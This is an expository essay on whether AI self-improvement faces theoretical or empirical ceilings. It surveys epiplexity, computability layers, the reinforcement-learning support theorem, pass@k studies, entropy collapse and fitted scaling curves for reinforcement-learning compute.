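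*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) uses the standard example of codebreaking, in which encrypted messages are intercepted from an opponent. By the classical measure, the messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, even though nobody without the key can read them. The paper therefore proposes measuring what a restricted class of models can predict from the data. Decryption creates usable information by this measure, which the paper describes as "invalidating" the data-processing inequality. That description is too strong, because the inequality still holds for the classical measure. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the same restricted measure to examine datasets, gives the better interpretation that processing makes existing information more usable but doesn't create any.

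### What a limited observer can learn

DeepMind's AlphaZero is a sharper example of the same puzzle. The rules of chess and the training algorithm fit into a short program, and rerunning it with the same random seed would, in principle, produce the same network. By Levin's measure, the trained network therefore contains hardly more information than the program. Yet it plays far better than any person, and its weights take up megabytes. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that the measure is at fault because it assumes an observer with unlimited time. Such an observer could work out all of chess from the rules and would have nothing to learn from AlphaZero.

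Their replacement starts from a time limit T. Consider every program P that assigns probabilities to possible data and runs within T steps. Describing data X with the help of P takes |P| bits for the program itself, plus an average of E[log₂ 1/P(X)] bits for whatever the program fails to predict. Let P* be the program that makes the total smallest. Then

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

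The first quantity, epiplexity, measures the structure that an observer with that much time can find in the data. The second, time-bounded entropy, measures what still looks random to that observer. A string of alternating zeros and ones scores low on both. Fair coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, since there is nothing to learn from them except that they are coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks on the data. The simpler of their two methods takes the area between the model's loss curve during training and its final loss, so data score highly if a model keeps learning from them for a long time.

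With these definitions, a deterministic computation can increase information. A good pseudorandom generator can stretch a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The Shannon entropy of the output is still at most 256 bits. But for an observer with realistic computing time, the time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits, because no feasible test distinguishes the output from coin tosses.

The order of the data also matters to an observer with limited computation. A one-way permutation f reshuffles all strings of n bits in a way that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If X is a random string and Y = f(X), an unlimited observer can work out either string from the other, so the pair contains n bits in either order. A limited observer who sees X first can compute Y, but one who sees Y first receives n bits and still finds X partly unpredictable. Assuming that one-way functions exist,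 as most of cryptography does, Finzi and colleagues prove that the difference in total information between the two orders grows faster than log n.

Neither theorem shows that computation can create the kind of information self-improvement needs. Both concern time-bounded entropy, which is the unlearnable part. Studying the output of a pseudorandom generator, for example, doesn't make a system more capable. For learnable structure, the paper proves only that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as log n, which it acknowledges is very modest. The case that computation can create useful structure therefore rests mostly on experiments.

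One set of experiments used cellular automata, rows of cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbors. Language models had to predict what a random row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. Under rule 15, they soon predicted perfectly. Under rule 30, which produced what looked like noise, they made no progress. Under rule 54, they kept improving with more computing power. The rules are about equally simple and take the same amount of computation to run, so the computation used to produce data doesn't determine how much a model can learn from it.

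Another experiment bears on the earlier point that the best possible imitator is an exact copy. Each training example contained a table of probabilities for moving between eight symbols, with some entries missing, followed by a sequence of 512 symbols generated from the complete table. The program that generated the data had every entry, so it never had to guess. To predict the sequence well, a model had to estimate the missing entries from the symbols it had already seen, and the trained models learned to do so. Matching a distribution can thus require a skill that the source of the data never used. The authors compare this to predicting the culprit's name in a murder mystery, which requires the reader to solve the case even though the writer can choose the culprit first.

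They also trained models on records of chess games in two formats. One gave the moves and then the final position, which can be worked out by following the moves. The other gave the final position first, so the model had to infer how the game might have reached it. Classical information theory assigns the same information to both formats, but epiplexity was higher in the second, although the models' predictions were worse. After further training on new tasks, the two groups of models were about equally good at chess puzzles, but those that had seen the position first were clearly better at judging which side had the better position.

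Epiplexity measures structure whether or not it is useful, so it doesn't measure ability, and more of it is not always better. When the team gave models of rule 54 enough computing power to step through the intermediate rows, the models abruptly learned the short exact rule, and the measured epiplexity dropped. The weaker models had needed more approximate knowledge about moving patterns and their collisions because they lacked the computing power to run the rule.

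Finzi and colleagues calculate that the epiplexity of any fixed dataset still approaches a limit as computing power grows, under the usual formulas for how a model's loss falls with size and data. The limit is proportional to the number of tokens raised to the power 1 − β, where β describes how quickly extra data reduce the loss. If β were 0.3, ten times as much data of the same kind would raise the limit about fivefold. A loop that computes new data can go past the limit for its old data, provided that the new data have structure its current model can learn. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses this condition as its test of whether self-play can continue.

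### Staying within one layer of computation

The argument from computability concerns problems that no program of a certain kind can solve, whatever data it has and however long it runs. In *The Computational Boundary of Inference*, Lu (2026) asks whether a system that keeps revising itself can ever become able to solve them.

Lu's definitions come from the classical theory of computation. An oracle A is an imaginary device that instantly answers any question of the form "is the number n in the set A?" A set B is computable from A, written B ≤_T A, if some program that can consult the oracle correctly decides, for every number, whether it belongs to B. The computational layer of A is everything computable from it:

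C(A) = {B : B ≤_T A}.

No layer C(A) contains every problem, because the halting problem for programs that can consult A always lies outside it. Mathematicians call this halting problem the jump of A and write it as A′.

Lu numbers all the programs that can consult A and models self-revision as a finite internal revision process. This process consists of a starting program e₀ and a computable rule F that turns each program's number into its successor's, so that e_{s+1} = F(e_s). The theorem is that at every finite stage s, whatever the current program decides is in C(A), so no program in the sequence solves A′.

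The theorem holds because every e_s is the number of a program that can consult A, and C(A) is defined as everything such programs can decide. The proof doesn't depend on F being computable. Even if an infallible adviser chose each successor, the result would still be a program that can consult A, so the theorem would still hold. It limits what a system can become, however good the improvement process is.

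Lu allows for one exception. Suppose a system is asked whether a program ever halts. It answers "no" at first, runs the program, and changes its answer to "yes" if the program stops. For every program, the answer is eventually right and stays right. Processes like this, whose answers eventually stop changing, can solve exactly the problems computable from A′. But there is no general way to know when an answer has become final. A later version of the paper, retitled *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proves that if a computable rule could always pick a moment when the answer is correct, the problem would already be in C(A). A system that must eventually act on its answers therefore gains little from the exception.

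How much this means for AI depends on the modeling assumptions. An ability here means correctly answering a yes-or-no question about every natural number, with unlimited time and memory. Ordinary computers have no oracle, so their layer is the set of all computable problems. A 1980 home computer with unlimited memory is in the same layer as Deep Blue and any superintelligence that might run on silicon chips.

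In the first version, Lu suggested that training could move a successor into a higher layer by building in guidance that its predecessor had to get from outside. The later version sharply restricts this idea. A fixed finite string, whatever its source, cannot take a solver out of C(A), because a program in C(A) could include the string in its code. A language model's weights are a finite string, so GPT-2 and the strongest models of 2026 are in the same layer, apart from any outside sources they consult, and all the progress between them took place within that layer. Lu states that practical gains can occur within a layer, and that the theory does not determine how fast they come or how much of AI development they could automate.

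The room for improvement inside a layer is enormous. Levin's 1984 paper mostly ignores running time, but a short passage describes a universal search method for problems whose solutions are easy to check. It solves any such problem as fast as the best possible program, up to a constant factor. That factor can grow exponentially with the length of the best program. For a program of only 1,000 bits, it could be around 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 302 digits. A problem solver that is optimal in this sense has been known since the 1970s, but the constant factor makes it useless in practice. A system that only reduced such factors could end up far ahead of everyone without leaving its layer.

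A follow-up paper, *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026), shows the difference on a small scale. It tested search procedures that repair programs made of seven logic gates, each of which could be AND, OR or XOR, giving 2,187 possible programs. A search that tried candidates blindly needed 1,094 calls to the checker on average. Another search kept every counterexample the checker returned and skipped candidates that conflicted with one, and it needed 10.42. Its saving in total computing was less than a hundredfold, because it still had to examine the candidates it skipped. Both searches could solve exactly the same problems. When the rules allowed changes to only the four gates nearest the inputs, just 81 of the programs were within reach, and no search strategy could find the others unless the rules were changed.

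### Whether people leave the layer

A superintelligence has to greatly exceed the best humans, so Lu's theorem would rule it out only if people can do something uncomputable and a system would have to do it too to greatly exceed them. Lu does not claim this, and the later version notes that the theorem doesn't show that people can decide arbitrary halting problems.

Levin thinks they cannot. In the 1984 paper, he proposed the Independence Postulate, a principle about the physical world. It concerns anything that one can locate with a short description, such as a library with a known address, and any sequence that one can define with a short mathematical formula. According to the postulate, the two share hardly any information beyond what their descriptions contain. Levin's example compares the library of all mathematical publications with the list of all true statements of arithmetic that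 have fewer than ten billion symbols. If he is right, the publications contain almost no information about that list as a whole, although they contain proofs of a great many statements on it.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that no program can generate a consistent set of axioms that settles every question of arithmetic. The postulate goes further and implies, as *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (2014) explains, that nobody can obtain such a set by any physical means, computational or otherwise. In *Forbidden Information*, Levin uses this argument against Gödel's own belief that informal human reasoning could answer any mathematical question.

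The postulate is a conjecture about nature, and no experiment has confirmed it. But anyone who argues from computability that machines have a ceiling must reject the postulate and also identify a human achievement that no computer could match because it depends on an uncomputable process. Even then, the ceiling would apply only to machines without access to that process. If the brain uses such a physical process, engineers might connect a computer to the same process, and the machine would then have what Lu calls an oracle.

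It is also unclear how much a system would gain from leaving the layer. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) describes a number, Ω, whose first 10,000 bits (about 1.2 kilobytes) would be enough to determine which programs shorter than 10,000 bits ever halt. But extracting the answers from those bits would take too long for any practical purpose, so a system that somehow obtained them would still be limited by time.

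### The introspection threshold

Another possible barrier is a system's limited knowledge of itself. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that machines below a certain level of complexity can only build machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build equally or more complex ones. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a similar threshold for self-improvement, which a system can cross only if it can form, access and use a sufficiently complete description of the part of itself that it is improving.

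They use Kleene's second recursion theorem, which guarantees that a program can obtain its own source code and compute with it, to construct a program that simulates and rewrites itself. They also prove that no general procedure can decide, for every possible modification, whether it would be an improvement. But human engineers have no such procedure either, and they still improve things by testing particular changes.

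The proposal does not yet prove a limit on self-improvement. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no single measure of a language model's complexity, and they call introspection only a "candidate necessary condition" for complete autonomous self-improvement in their formal setting. They judge from a review of experiments and architectures that current models fall short of the threshold, and they state that this doesn't follow from Kleene's theorem alone.

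Developers can easily give an AI agent a complete description of itself by giving it access to its own weights and training code. The agent may lack the skill to use that description, but this skill could improve like any other. Successful self-improvement loops do not always need a self-description either. DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved at mathematics without examining its own weights. Even if the threshold exists, the analogy offers little support for a permanent limit, because von Neumann thought that above the critical size the process could become "explosive".

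## Solutions the model never samples

A verifier corrects the model from outside, so the limits on closed loops do not determine how far reinforcement learning can go. But the verifier can score only the answers the model produces, so if the model never produces a solution to a problem, training has nothing to reward. On this view, reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve but never teaches it to solve new ones.

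### From the policy gradient to a theorem

Let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives to an answer y, and let the reward R(y) be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The average reward is

J = Σ π(y)R(y).

Policy-gradient methods, which include the one DeepSeek used, change the weights in the direction that raises J fastest. In the simplest case, the model stores a separate score for each answer. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The slope of J with respect to the score of answer y is then

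π(y)(R(y) − J).

The untrained three-answer policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and only A is correct. J is therefore 0.2, and the slopes are +0.16 for A, −0.10 for B and −0.06 for C, so training favors A. Suppose a fourth answer, D, is also correct but has a probability of zero. Its slope is 0 × 0.8 = 0, so training doesn't raise its score. If D had a probability of one in a million, its slope would be positive but only 1/200,000 of A's.

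Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, turned this observation into a theorem. Let q be the base model's distribution over answers to some question, and π_θ the distribution after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Counting only correct answers,

supp(π_θ) ⊆ supp(q),

which means that the trained model can give a correct answer only if the base model could. The proof is by induction. Training starts from the base model. An answer with a probability of zero never turns up among the samples, so it contributes nothing to the update and still has a probability of zero afterward. The same reasoning covers the next update and every later one. It follows that, as k grows without limit, the trained model's pass@k cannot end up above the base model's.

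The theorem assumes that the model learns only from its own samples and that the base model gives some correct answers a probability of exactly zero. The proof also assumes, without stating it, that rewarding one answer cannot raise another answer's probability from zero. That assumption holds if the model stores a separate score for each answer, as in a table. But a neural network computes all its answers with the same weights, so an update that rewards one answer may also raise the probability of another. The proof leaves out this generalization, which is the main reason to train a network instead of filling in a table.

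The assumption that some solutions have a probability of exactly zero also fails, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. A language model applies softmax at every step, so every possible next token, and therefore every finite text, has a positive probability. If a correct answer exists, both models' pass@k then approaches 1 as k grows, and the claim about the limit reduces to 1 ≤ 1.

### The cost of rare answers

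The practical form of the argument, that a positive probability can still be too small to be useful, is much more serious than the theorem. If a model gives a correct answer with probability p, it needs 1/p attempts on average to produce one. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in its whole training run. If its chance of answering correctly had stayed at one in a million on every question, the run would have produced about five correct answers.

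Wu and colleagues try to capture it by counting only correct answers whose probability exceeds a cutoff τ, such as 1 in 10,000. They prove that after an update, an answer that the base model had placed below the cutoff has a probability of at most

γ + (1 − γ)e^β(τ + √(2δ)).

Here γ is the share of deliberate exploration, β is the strength of the reward, and δ is the upper limit on the policy's KL divergence from the base model before the update, in natural-logarithm units. They conclude that rare answers stay negligible under typical settings, but the bound is too loose to show this. With γ = 0, β = 1 and δ = 0.01, it allows a rare answer's probability to reach 38%. For the bound to guarantee a probability below 1 in 1,000, δ would have to be below about 0.00000004.

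Another of their results suggests that the main obstacle is finding a correct answer the first time, not the distance from the base model. If the base model is right with probability p, the closest policy that is always right has a KL divergence of log₂(1/p) bits from it. That is 2.3 bits for p = 0.2 and only 20 bits for p = one in a million. As correct answers become rarer, the divergence grows slowly, but the number of attempts needed to find one grows in proportion to 1/p.

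### When the base model overtakes

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the best-known measurements in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with versions of the same models trained with reinforcement learning, and gave both many attempts at each problem. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion, on six benchmarks ranging from grade-school word problems to the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). They ran similar comparisons on programming and on problems with images.

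The trained models did better with one attempt per problem. With more attempts, usually tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues also found that the base models were already likely to write the trained models' solutions, and that six reinforcement-learning algorithms performed about equally. They concluded that the base model limits what current training of this kind can achieve. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

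Curves like these can cross when training makes a model's results more uneven across problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. Suppose that a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of two problems, and that training raises one chance to 90% but lowers the other to 0.1%. With one attempt per problem, training raises the average score from 10% to 45%. With seven attempts, the base model is slightly ahead, at 52% to 50%. With 100, the base model scores nearly 100%, while the trained model scores 55%.

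So pass@k at large k measures breadth, the share of problems on which a correct answer is common enough to appear in k attempts, rather than support. In this example, 10,000 attempts would bring the trained model back to almost 100%. The usual sampling settings widen the gap between breadth and support further. At each step, Yue and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability, so some answers in the models' support could never appear.

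With a large k, a model can also score well by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would get about 64% of the problems right within 1,024 attempts each. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On the grade-school benchmark, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The base models could therefore solve most of the checked problems with sound reasoning. However, pass@k doesn't measure how hard it would be for someone without an answer key to find the one good solution among hundreds of bad ones.

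Even if reinforcement learning could never take a model beyond the problems its base model can solve, that limit would depend on k, the number of attempts the base model is allowed. A model that solved on its first attempt everything its base model could solve in a million attempts would be far more capable than the base model seems in ordinary use. Nobody has shown that such a model would fall short of superintelligence.

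The later version of *The Invisible Leash*, whose subtitle changes "may not escape" to "may or may not escape", counts gains and losses problem by problem. Every model it tested lost more problems than it gained through training, although both numbers could be small. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, kept 2,474 problems within reach, gained 16 and lost 23. Longer training sometimes made results worse. In one run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, pass@256 on a set of olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7% over 300 updates.

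Rewarding correct answers does not have to cause this loss of breadth. The later version also analyzes an ideal update, which multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor and lowers the probabilities of the wrong answers to compensate. Under this update, pass@k cannot fall for any k. Entropy need not fall either, contrary to the first version's claim. If the only correct answer goes from 10% to 50% and a single wrong answer has the rest, entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. The measured losses must therefore come from differences between real training and this ideal. For example, real training uses only a few samples, and an update for one question also changes the answers to others.

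### Solutions that were out of reach

Some experiments also found gains at large k. *ProRL* (2025) argued that reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve if training runs long enough, covers varied tasks and keeps the policy's entropy from collapsing. Its method also periodically replaces the reference model for the KL penalty, as DeepSeek did. Wu and colleagues compared the resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model with its starting model on automatically generated puzzles.

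| Puzzle | Starting model | After *ProRL* training |
|---|---|---|
| Dice probabilities | 0% in 1 attempt, 54% in 2,048, 100% in 8,192 | 18% in 1 attempt, 98% in 16, 100% in 32 |
| Coloring a graph with 20 points | 0% in 1 attempt, 90% in 4,096 | 88% in 1 attempt, 100% in 8 |
| Boxnet, a planning puzzle | 2% in 1 attempt, 35% in 16,384 | 10% in 1 attempt, 49% in 16,384 |

Both models reach 100% on the dice problems, so Wu and colleagues count the result as preserving old abilities, but training cut the number of attempts needed to solve every problem from thousands to 32. In practice, this gives the model a skill it previously lacked, both for users and for a loop that has to learn from 16 attempts per question. On boxnet, the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. But on puzzles about counting animals' legs, it did better only at first. It levelled off at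 30% after two attempts, and the starting model eventually passed it.

It is hard to know whether a trained model has found something new when nobody knows everything in its pretraining data. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by pretraining a small model from scratch on an artificial language with 20 symbols. Its rules replace one symbol with a string, or a string with one symbol. One rule might allow *ae* to become *c*, and another might allow *bc* to become *a*. The pretraining text applied one rule at a time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model to reduce long strings to a single target symbol, and rewarded it only when the final symbol was right and the answer was correctly formatted.

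Answers could be at most 256 tokens long, which was too short to solve the harder problems one rule at a time. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. The trained model solved some within 16 attempts, although its training had not included those levels. It did so by using new, valid shortcuts, such as turning *bae* directly into *a*, which combines the two rules above. These shortcuts became common about 5,000 updates into training and outnumbered single-rule steps after about 12,500.

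Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried filtered self-training on the same problems. The model improved faster at first and then leveled off, and many of the shortcuts it learned were invalid. Filtered self-training imitates only successes, so the model also learned steps that had succeeded by luck, whereas reinforcement learning discourages steps that are more common in failures.

A similar experiment used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, to simplify logic circuits. On four increasingly difficult levels of 40 circuits each, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits within 16 attempts. Before training, it had rarely solved any of them even with 1,024 attempts. The trained model also applied one type of shortcut that no training problem had required, and did so correctly on seven of nine circuits.

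These experiments are good evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning only makes complete, already available solutions more likely. But the limit on answer length is artificial, and with more room the pretrained models might have solved the same problems by ordinary steps. The models invented shorter ways of doing things they could already do. These shortcuts also depended on pretraining, since they hardly developed in a model whose pretraining text contained the same proportion of simplifying steps but fewer of them in a row.

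### Twenty steps in a row

Combining steps the model already knows can also make a solution reachable. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, all of which must be right, and the model has an independent 0.5 probability of getting each one right. It completes the task with probability 0.5²⁰, or about once in a million attempts. With groups of 16 attempts, only about one group in 65,000 would contain a success, so training directly on the task would make almost no progress.

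Suppose the model now practices on four-step tasks of the same kind. It completes these 6% of the time, so about 64% of groups contain at least one success and the model can learn from them. If practice raises its accuracy to 0.9 per step, it will complete the 20-step task about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), even if it has never seen one before. About 87% of groups would then contain a success, so training on the 20-step task can begin.

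| Accuracy per step | Average attempts for one 20-step success | Longest task with at least a 1-in-16 chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,048,576 | 4 steps |
| 0.7 | about 1,250 | 7 steps |
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 26 steps |
| 0.99 | 1.2 | 275 steps |

Wang and colleagues tested this mechanism with four invented systems of algebra, based on sources such as knitting instructions and the turns of a Rubik's cube. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models only on problems with a single operation and tested them on problems with two to five. Of the test problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% became solvable at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60% on those. The product of the models' accuracies on the separate steps predicted their accuracy on whole problems well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

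A run of 128 failures is compatible with a success rate of up to about 2.3%, so it doesn't prove that the chance of success was tiny. But a rise from at most 2.3% to an average of 60% is still large. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations that they had previously done well, though this mostly didn't happen with the Qwen models.

The arithmetic depends on the task being divisible. If 19 of the 20 steps are easy to practice but the last requires an idea the model has only once in a million attempts, raising the other 19 to 0.9 still leaves about seven million attempts per success. Errors in real reasoning also aren't independent, because a misunderstanding at the start can spoil everything after it. The sampling barrier remains serious for problems that need a single rare insight and have no easier related problems to practice on. It isn't clear how many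 important problems are like this. Mathematicians and scientists usually reach a difficult result through partial results, special cases and other people's techniques, which suggests that much of the work can be divided, though perhaps not all of it.

### Starting again from the last model

The sampling argument establishes a ceiling only if the tasks and the starting model stay fixed and the model gets no intermediate practice. Partial credit can break the last condition even when the tasks stay the same. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write programs in Q, an unusual programming language for financial data. The model initially solved none of the test problems. Passing two of five tests earned part of the reward, so the model could still learn from ordinary reinforcement learning, which raised its success rate to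 5.0%.

They then put worked examples in half of the training prompts and gradually withdrew them. The success rate rose to 26.3% on test prompts without examples. The probability p depends on the prompt as well as the model, so a hint can make a rare answer common enough to reward, and training can then make it common without the hint. However, the examples came from outside the loop.

The support theorem formally covers repeated rounds of training, each starting from the last model, since an answer with a probability of exactly zero would stay at zero through any number of rounds. But the practical barrier is the number of attempts needed to sample an answer, which averages 1/p if the current model produces it with probability p, and p can rise each round. An answer that appeared once in a million attempts under the base model may appear once in ten under the third-round model. The base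 model's pass@k then no longer limits what the loop can find, although the first round still has to begin with something the base model can do.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran three such rounds on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At the start of each round, they sampled 256 answers per training problem to find out which ones the current model could solve. They showed the model between 20 and 43 solutions, written by a teacher model, to problems at the edge of its ability, and then applied reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Across the five models, there were 538 cases in which a base model failed a test problem in all 256 attempts. The final models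 solved the problem in 226 of these cases, but failed in 38 cases where the base model had succeeded.

This shows that the base model's pass@256 is not a ceiling for repeated rounds with a little outside help. It is weaker evidence about a loop that runs alone, because the teacher supplied the kind of solutions that, under the sampling argument, the model never samples. Progress also slowed quickly when the pool of problems stayed the same. Out of 1,948 training problems, one Qwen model left 113 unsolved at the start and 41, 43 and 45 after rounds one, two and three. Another went from 61 to 49, 46 and 51. Only the third model with published counts improved in every round, from 88 to 71, 58 and 48.

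An earlier round of training can make a later one harder. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained models first to follow formatting instructions and then to solve mathematics problems. In the second stage, the share of problems that the model solved on some attempts but not others fell from 33.6% to 1.6% within 20 updates. The model always solved nearly half of the problems and never solved almost all the rest, which left it very little to learn from. The instruction training had taught it to begin with a direct answer instead of step-by-step reasoning. Changing only the opening of a response affected how often the model reached a correct solution, which suggests that it still had the mathematical ability. Wei and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the numbers might differ in a repeat run.

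These failures limit particular training schedules, and developers can respond by preserving variety or changing the problems. Any fixed set of problems runs out, so continuing the loop requires new ones that the latest model solves only some of the time. People can write these problems, or the model can, as in some self-play systems.

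## Reward curves that flatten as computing power grows

Some researchers look for a ceiling by measurement rather than proof. They plot a model's score against the computing power used for reinforcement learning, fit a curve to the points, and see where it levels off.

On a fixed set of tasks, the curve must eventually level off because the score is an average pass rate and cannot exceed 100%. Learning also slows as the score approaches 100%. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at each question. If it is right 90% of the time, 81% of these groups of 16 contain at least one mistake, so the model can still learn from most of them. At 99% the share falls to 15%, and at 99.9% to under 2%. A curve that flattens near 100% may therefore mean only that the tasks have become too easy, so the curves that matter for this question are those that flatten well below 100%.

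### Spending entropy

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that models improve by becoming less varied, and that a short formula describes the exchange:

R = −a·e^H + b

R is the model's score, H is the entropy of its policy (in natural-logarithm units), and a and b are positive constants that the researchers fit to the data. Entropy cannot be negative, so e^H is at least 1 and the score is at most b − a. For example, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, a model with an entropy of 0.6 scores 34% and can never score more than 50%.

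The model reaches the maximum when H is zero, which means it always gives the same answer to the same question. It then has no differences in reward to learn from, so its score stops changing and stays at the share of questions it already gets right. Cui and colleagues trained 11 open models from four families, using three algorithms and no KL penalty. In the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, the models lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual gain. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, a follow-up study from November 2025, found that the further a model's entropy collapsed, the less well its confidence matched its accuracy.

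Entropy falls when training raises the probability of tokens that were already likely, because this narrows the distribution. For most of the training, the tokens that earned above-average reward tended to be ones the model already preferred. Cui and colleagues therefore held back the updates that contributed most to the narrowing. Their Clip-Cov method limits those updates directly, and KL-Cov puts a KL penalty on them. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running both methods in that training library, gives their results on seven benchmarks. GRPO is the algorithm DeepSeek used, and clip-higher is an older remedy that lets the probabilities of unlikely tokens rise further, which widens the distribution.

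| Training method | 7-billion-parameter model, average | 32-billion-parameter model, average | 32-billion-parameter model, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% | 21.8% |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 38.8% | 47.2% | 35.6% |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% | 32.3% |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% | 36.8% |

With KL-Cov, entropy stayed more than ten times as high as the level it settled at under ordinary GRPO. A model with that much entropy would score lower than the GRPO model on the original curve, but this one scored higher, so it must have been on a different curve. The maximum of b − a applies to training that lets entropy run out. The new curve may well have a maximum too, but nobody could have calculated it from the old curve.

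### The S-shaped curve

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues fitted a formula with an explicit ceiling. C is the computing power spent on reinforcement learning:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

The score starts at R₀ and approaches A, the asymptote. C_mid is the amount of computing power that produces half of the total gain, and B sets the steepness. If B is 2, the model has made 90% of the total gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times. If B is 1, it has made 75% and 91% at those points.

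The study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip). Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters, which the team trained on mathematics problems and tested on 1,000 others kept out of training. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the next 50,000. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours matched the results up to 45,000. The team estimated the uncertainty in A at about 0.02 from three repeats of one run.

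These tests are good evidence that the formula can predict what happens when computing power doubles or triples. The asymptote is a bolder prediction because it concerns a run that never ends, and it changed when the team changed its training methods. In one case, because of rounding, the software that generated answers and the software that updated the model calculated slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the asymptote, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. The lower figure was therefore partly the result of a software problem, not the most that reinforcement learning could do for this model.

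Better loss functions, larger batches and longer answers also raised A, and so did dropping questions that the model already got right at least 90% of the time. The larger model had a much higher A, and it passed the smaller one's score with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Other choices, such as how to scale the rewards, mostly changed how quickly the model approached A. Once the team had combined the best choices into one recipe, undoing any single one barely changed A and mainly made training less efficient, so the effects don't simply add up.

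### A plateau or a straight line

It can be hard to tell from the data whether there is a plateau, because the S-curve is almost straight near its midpoint when the horizontal axis is logarithmic. With B = 1, the model has made 33.3% of its total gain at half the midpoint and 66.7% at twice the midpoint. A straight line with the same slope at the midpoint gives 32.7% and 67.3%. The difference is clear by ten times the midpoint, where the curve is at 91% and the line is at 108%.

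Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, encountered this problem with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained one copy on mathematics and another on mathematics and programming, then fitted both formulas to the first 200 updates. The fits were often nearly indistinguishable. They then continued training to 350 updates, using almost twice the computing power. The copy trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the other leveled off. Predictions were also more accurate for mathematics tests than for programming and planning tests.

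Cheng and colleagues derived both formulas from a simplified model of training, but only as approximations over a limited range, so the theory gives no reason to trust either formula far beyond the data. The pass rate can't follow a straight line forever, because it can't exceed 100%, but it could follow one for a long time and then level off much higher than an early S-curve fit suggests. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) interprets the plateau as a fixed point of the training process, a state that further updates leave unchanged. Under that interpretation, too, a different training process can have a different plateau.

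The choice of score also affects how well a curve can be extrapolated. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained small networks, not language models, to play the video games Starpilot and Craftax. The average number of points per game was hard to extrapolate, so they compared agents in pairs on the same levels, counted the higher scorer as the winner, and gave each agent an Elo rating, as in chess. Each tenfold increase in computing power added about 241 rating points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of that size means winning about four times in five. The trend supported predictions for up to 100 times as much computing power.

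An Elo rating has no maximum, so the scale doesn't force the curve to flatten, but the games may, since two perfect players would only tie. Zheng and colleagues also doubt that every environment has a scaling law, because the best model size in Craftax did not grow steadily with computing power.

### At most one bit per attempt

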